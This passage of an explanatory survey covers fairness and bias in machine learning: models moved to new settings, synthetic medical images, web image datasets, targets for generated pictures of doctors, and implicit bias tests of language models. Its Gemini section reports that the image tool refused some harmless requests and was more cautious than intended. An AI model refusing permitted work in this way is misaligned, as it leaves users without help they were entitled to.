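A simulation showed how this can happen. The researchers let the link between inputs and outcome change over time in one group but not in the other. Adding older data then made predictions worse for the first group and better for the second, because the old records pulled the model towards the pattern that still held in the second group. When the researchers changed only one group's inputs, the gap between the groups stayed flat.

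This matches the decomposition from the hospitals, in which a gap opens when moving a model affects one group's errors more than another's. No group was worst off at every college, so an audit at one college would not show which group is worst off at another. The study covers only one state and one outcome. It also uses AUROC, which ignores cutoffs, so a model could rank students equally well in every group and still wrongly flag more students in one of them.

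### Faces in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

*Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with a much more visible shift. It contains 100,000 faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labelled each image. Researchers train a model on three of the styles and test it on the fourth.

Six methods designed to stay fair in new settings predicted whether a face belonged to an elderly person. Averaged over the four held-out styles, their equalized odds gaps were 13 to 15 percentage points between men and women and 15 to 18 points between Black people and others. Accuracy was 75% to 82% in the tests by gender and 69% to 75% in the tests by race.

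Five other methods, tested separately on a mix of all the styles, had demographic parity gaps of 7 to 9 points by gender, compared with roughly 13 to 15 points for the six methods tested on a new style. By race, the gaps were 14 to 16 points with mixed styles and only slightly larger on a new one. The comparison is rough because the methods were different. The fairness tests on new styles did not include ordinary training, so they don't show whether the specialised methods improved on it.

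The benchmark is useful for testing whether a method can cope with a drastic change in appearance. It is less useful for a model that moves between hospitals or employers, where the images or files look much the same but the people and their circumstances differ.

### Synthetic images for under-represented groups

Instead of removing information about a group, a developer can add examples of it. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, generated the extra examples with diffusion models, which learn to produce new images similar to those in their training data. The method has three steps:

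1. Train a diffusion model on labelled images and, where available, unlabelled ones. The user can then request an image with a particular diagnosis and, if the labels include it, a particular sex or hospital.
2. Generate images with equal numbers from each group, keeping each diagnosis as common as in the original data.
3. Train the diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

The researchers tested it on three kinds of image. The changes in the table are relative to a model trained without synthetic images, except where it gives percentage points.

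| Images | Outside test data | Diagnostic performance | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph tissue, to find breast cancer cells | An unseen hospital | Accuracy 48.5% higher | 20 points smaller between the training hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | A collection from another institution | Average AUROC 5.2% higher | 44.6% smaller between the sexes |
| Skin conditions | Patients in Australia | 63.5% more high-risk cases detected | 7.5 times smaller between the sexes |

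The improvements are large, but some comparisons overstate the method's benefit. In the tissue test, the best model combined synthetic images with random colour changes, which imitate differences in how hospitals stain their samples. Its accuracy was only 3.2% higher than that of a model that used the colour changes alone.

The skin result comes from a version of the data in which the researchers had cut the under-represented sex to at most 100 training images. They had also trained the diffusion model on unlabelled images from the outside populations, so those populations were not entirely new to the method. The X-ray test is closer to a move to an unknown hospital, since the diffusion model had seen no images from the outside collection. The gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7% on images from the original source, but the researchers could not check for the same improvement in the outside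 collection because it doesn't record race.

Synthetic images address under-representation, including when a group is too small for a model to learn its distinctive features, but they can't correct label bias. A diffusion model trained on the firm's ratings in World 2 would produce more files in which good performers from group B have poor ratings. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator can pass on inequities in its training data that people may not notice in the images. It may also produce wrong images for a rare group, or only a narrow range of them, and the diagnostic model would then make confident mistakes.

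They recommend collecting more real data and using synthetic images only as a supplement. They also recommend testing on real images, ideally from outside the original source. A hospital that adopts the method would therefore still need some reliably labelled images from its own patients, with enough people from each group to measure the gap between groups.

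## Pretrained language and image models

During *pretraining*, a general language or image model learns one representation from text or images gathered across the web, and other people then use it for thousands of tasks. Its developer does not know whom the model will serve, unlike a hospital that tests a diagnostic model on its own patients. The population is nearly everyone, and Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful representation is fair for every population.

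### Web data without group labels

Almost every method described so far requires knowing each person's group, which web data rarely include. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz et al., 2025) used software to infer gender and race or ethnicity for people in a collection of 400 million captioned web images, which developers use to train image models. Of the 200 million people classified, about 42% looked male and 35% female. White people were the largest racial group, at about 28%, but more than half showed no clear sign of race or ethnicity. Two human judges agreed only moderately about race (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

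LAION-400M isn't a sample of any defined population, since some people appear in many web images and others in none. Women make up a smaller share of the people in it than of the world's population, but that may be the wrong comparison for pictures of doctors or soldiers. A developer who wanted to reweight the dataset would first have to decide which population the images should represent.

The captions also link groups with topics. Among images with crime-related words in their captions, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was three times as high as in the whole dataset, and the share who looked Black was 51% higher.

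Models trained on such data show similar associations. For 2,261 words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers compared how often the captioned images showed women with how strongly CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated each word with women. A straight-line relationship explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words for CLIP, and about 64% for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers did not retrain any model on altered data, so these results show only a correlation. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white.

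### What "a photo of a doctor" should show

A generator that copied its training data exactly could still be unfair, so someone must choose a target. As an invented example, suppose that country X has three times as many doctors as country Y, and that 30% of doctors in X and 70% in Y are women. The table shows how many of 100 generated doctors would be women.

| Target | Shown to users in X | Shown to users in Y |
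|---|---|---|
| The workforce in the user's country | 30 | 70 |
| The combined workforce | 40 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| The shares expected without past barriers | Unknown | Unknown |

If generated pictures of doctors match the workforce, people who see many of them get a roughly correct idea of who practises medicine, and anyone can check the model against official statistics without first agreeing on what justice requires. But the prompt doesn't specify a country, so it is unclear which country's workforce the pictures should match. Girrbach and colleagues note that earlier studies compared image models with US labour statistics, which would be a poor standard for users in other countries.

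Supporters of equal shares can reply that the prompt doesn't specify a gender. If a popular generator mostly draws male doctors, it may also discourage girls from considering medicine, which would help preserve the imbalance it copies. Setting this target doesn't require choosing a country or a causal model, but it does require choosing a list of groups. Girrbach and colleagues use seven racial and ethnic categories, three of which are Asian, so equal shares would make 43% of the doctors Asian. Merging those three categories would reduce this to 20%.

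The third target, a version of the fair world, corrects only the differences that injustice caused. If medical schools in X excluded women for decades, the 30% is partly a result of that exclusion, and there is little reason to repeat it in every new picture. If women would choose medicine more often than men in a fair world, the pictures could show that too. But nobody knows what the shares would be in a fair world. The shares among recent graduates might help us estimate them, but pressures at home and at school may still affect who applies.

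All three positions reject a generator that always draws the most typical doctor, which could turn a workforce that is 70% men into pictures that show only men. Different positions can also suit different requests. If a user asks what share of doctors in X are women, the correct answer is 30%. A generic picture doesn't state that share, so showing a varied set of doctors misleads few people. For an illustrated report on X's health service, matching the workforce is the better target.

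### Why historical prompts differ

Google's Gemini had trouble with this distinction. In February 2024, Google withdrew Gemini's feature for generating images of people, three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over apparent refusals to show white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

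In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players, for example, probably want to see one. The tuning failed to allow for prompts where a range is clearly wrong. Gemini also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that Google had not meant Gemini to refuse images of any group, and that users who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting should get exactly what they ask for.

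A prompt for German soldiers in 1943 refers to a specific population, so it is clear which country the pictures should match. The case for correcting past barriers also fails here, because racial exclusion was central to the Nazi regime and a picture of a racially mixed army hides it. The critics' best argument is that such a picture can mislead viewers who don't know the history. That argument doesn't count against variety in pictures of present-day football players.

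Some prompts are harder to classify. "A doctor in 1900" gives a date but no place. Most doctors then were men, but some were women, so a generator that never showed a woman for this prompt would also be inaccurate.

### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a pretrained model by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. If bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning, correcting the pretrained model could help every later user. Otherwise, each user has to correct their own data.

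*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested this with RoBERTa, a language model. One task was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Reducing the model's association of occupations with "he" or "she" before fine-tuning made almost no difference to the fine-tuned model, which still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones, however strong the correction.

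The fine-tuning data explained much more. A 10% increase in the share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Yet balancing the number of biographies by gender barely changed the result, perhaps because the texts still described women and men differently. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, deleting every mention of groups such as gay people from the fine-tuning data reduced bias only in models without pretraining. Pretraining therefore mattered, even though correcting the pretrained model before fine-tuning had little effect.

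*Bias mitigation* can also be done in an extra round of training before the final task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested this approach on four language tasks and found that it can reduce bias later. Steed and colleagues cite this finding and consider their own results compatible with it.

In image models, the result depends on how much of the model the developer retrains. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a simple linear classifier. Each training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ changes the classifier's weights $w$ by

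$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The change always points along $x_i$. If a feature never appears in the new data, its weight never changes, and the classifier keeps whatever it learned about that feature in pretraining.

The researchers trained a model to classify faces as old or young, using photographs in which older men and younger women were over-represented. They then retrained only its last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age. The model still tended to classify men as old and women as young. In another experiment, they added a yellow square to some of the dog images used for pretraining. Spreading the square evenly across the classes in the new data removed the model's reliance on it when they retrained every layer, but not when they retrained only the last.

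Retraining only the last layer is close to what a vendor would do in the 2013 proposal. A developer who can change the whole model has a better chance of correcting inherited bias. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that image models inherit bias, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with almost no loss in performance.

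### Bias after prompting

Many users now adapt a language model only by writing a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3 on 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun. The model had to decide which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female, once using the model's word probabilities and again after prompting it with multiple-choice questions.

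Across 40 occupations, the gaps with and without prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. But the correlation would be 1 even if prompting halved every gap, because correlation ignores overall size. In Llama 3 70B, prompting cut the average gap from 22 percentage points to 10. The high correlation is also less surprising because both measurements used the same sentences and weights.

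*Instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the average gap from 41 points to 34 in Mistral and from 31 to 29 in Falcon. The gaps before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon.

Prompts designed to remove bias had mixed results. The most successful existing prompt first replaces the original terms with neutral placeholders. It cut Llama 3 8B's average gap from 28 points to 6 and the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon. Prompts asserting the opposite stereotype, such as that all flutists are men, made the correlation in Llama 3 8B negative (−0.62) and left an average gap of 18 points, so they partly reversed the bias instead of removing it.

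### Direct and indirect tests

A direct test asks a model whether it agrees with a stereotype. Indirect tests look for the same association in a task that doesn't mention it. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted one from psychology, where researchers time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The language-model version gives the model a list of words about careers and families and asks it to attach a name, such as Ben or Julia, to each. The score is

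$$\text{share of career words given to Ben}+\text{share of family words given to Julia}-1$$

A model that assigns six of seven career words to Ben and five of seven family words to Julia scores 0.57. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every choice follows the stereotype.

Models that pass direct tests for bias often fail indirect ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), summarising the 2024 results, reports that GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard direct tests but significant bias on the indirect test, and that larger models tended to be more biased. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked directly, but in word association tests they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

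*Alignment training*, which developers use to make answers helpful and harmless, may widen the difference between the bias a model states and the bias in its word associations. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. The model's agreement with statements linking "black" to negative traits, guilt or weapons fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when it had to assign such words to "black" or "white", it assigned 91.4% of them to "black", up from 64.1% before the training. An unbiased model would assign about 50%.

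Sun and colleagues examined the smaller Llama 3 8B to find out why. After alignment training, it represented "black" and "white" in the indirect test mainly as colours, so the training that suppresses racist answers probably had no effect there. When they replaced its internal representation of the two words with one taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement adds information about race, which a fair encoder would remove.

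A less worrying explanation for these results is that the model may be treating "black" as a colour and reproducing its use in phrases such as "black market", rather than an association with Black people. When the test used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the larger aligned model gave biased answers 38.5% of the time, below the neutral level. The word test can therefore overstate racial bias, although a model that fails to detect a reference to race could still do harm.

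Some newer models do better if they write out intermediate steps before answering, usually called reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave four model families the word association test on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each:

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
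| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference between them. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause". It also had almost no effect on associations with skin tone, where "dark" and "light" have many other meanings. The models that improved may therefore have detected a stereotype and corrected for it. That would make their answers fairer on familiar stereotypes without removing the association.

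### Cues in place of group names

Word lists are far from ordinary use. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) instead described two people in a short story and asked a question that the story didn't answer, such as which of them has trouble remembering things. The correct answer was always "unknown". One version of the story named the groups, for example an old man and a young one, while the other gave only cues, such as wrinkles and smooth skin. The researchers kept the 60 of 140 candidate cues that human annotators reliably linked to the intended group.

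The bias score is the share of questions on which the model guessed, multiplied by how far its guesses favoured the stereotype. It is 0 if the model never guesses or if its guesses balance out.

| Model | Correct, groups named | Correct, cues only | Bias, groups named | Bias, cues only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models (average) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
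| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, had much higher bias scores when given only cues. When the researchers replaced the cues with irrelevant details such as a blue pen, these models answered at least 93% of the questions correctly, so the cues caused the errors. GPT-5-mini also guessed often, but its low bias score implies that only slightly more than half of its guesses followed the stereotype. The three closed models are small versions and answered only 600 questions, so these results may not hold for their developers' strongest models.

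The open-weight models scored worst on caste, with an average of 0.60. Several scores for gender were near zero, perhaps because researchers and developers have studied it most. Five worked examples in the prompt reduced the overall score from 0.31 to 0.06, but the score for caste was still 0.23. The examples came from the same benchmark, and the models may have partly learned its format from them, so the improvement could be smaller in ordinary conversation.

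The benchmark avoids the dispute over pictures of doctors by making "unknown" the correct answer. This is reasonable even where groups really differ. For example, memory problems are more common in old age, but that doesn't establish which of two particular people has them.

### Searching for bias inside the model

If a few components of a model caused its bias, a developer could reduce the bias for all later users by switching those components off. Researchers have several methods of looking for such components among the *attention heads*, small parts of a language model that control how earlier words influence the processing of later ones. Sivakumar and colleagues found a few unusually biased heads and removed some of the bias by adjusting them.

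Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, closely tested one method on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method asks the model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, using one prompt that requests a direct answer and another that requests step-by-step reasoning. An answer counts as unfair if the model picks a group and fair if the model declines. The method then scores each head by its contribution to the two kinds of answer and switches off the heads that score high only for unfair ones.

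The scores varied mainly with the prompt the model received. They had first seemed to measure the length of the answers, because a map of which heads respond to length had a correlation of −0.95 with the supposed bias map in Qwen, and several further checks agreed. Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Length explained only 1% of the variation in scores among the brief answers, which ruled out that explanation. The choice among the four prompts explained 64% of the variation across all answers.

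The scores might still partly reflect bias, but the method can't establish this. Among the brief answers, the unfair ones almost always named a group and the fair ones almost never did, so a head that responds to the word "women" would look the same as one that causes unfair answers.

Switching off the selected heads didn't make the models fairer. The share of unfair answers rose from 76% to 78% in Qwen and from 71% to 80% in Llama. Switching off the heads selected under a different reading of the method's instructions raised Qwen's share to 87%. In Llama, this appeared to cut the share by 13 percentage points, but 31% of the answers had become impossible to classify, so Alam excluded that result. Switching off heads selected for fair answers clearly made the models refuse less often, so the experiment could detect the influence of some heads.

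Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. On a separate set of 61 questions, Qwen gave unfair answers 97% of the time when the prompt assigned it a persona and 18% of the time without one.

Alam used 60 questions to select the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and tested only two fairly small models in compressed form. Particular heads may still carry bias. To show that they do, researchers would need to keep the prompt the same for fair and unfair answers, or compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so that a head's score could not simply reflect the wording.
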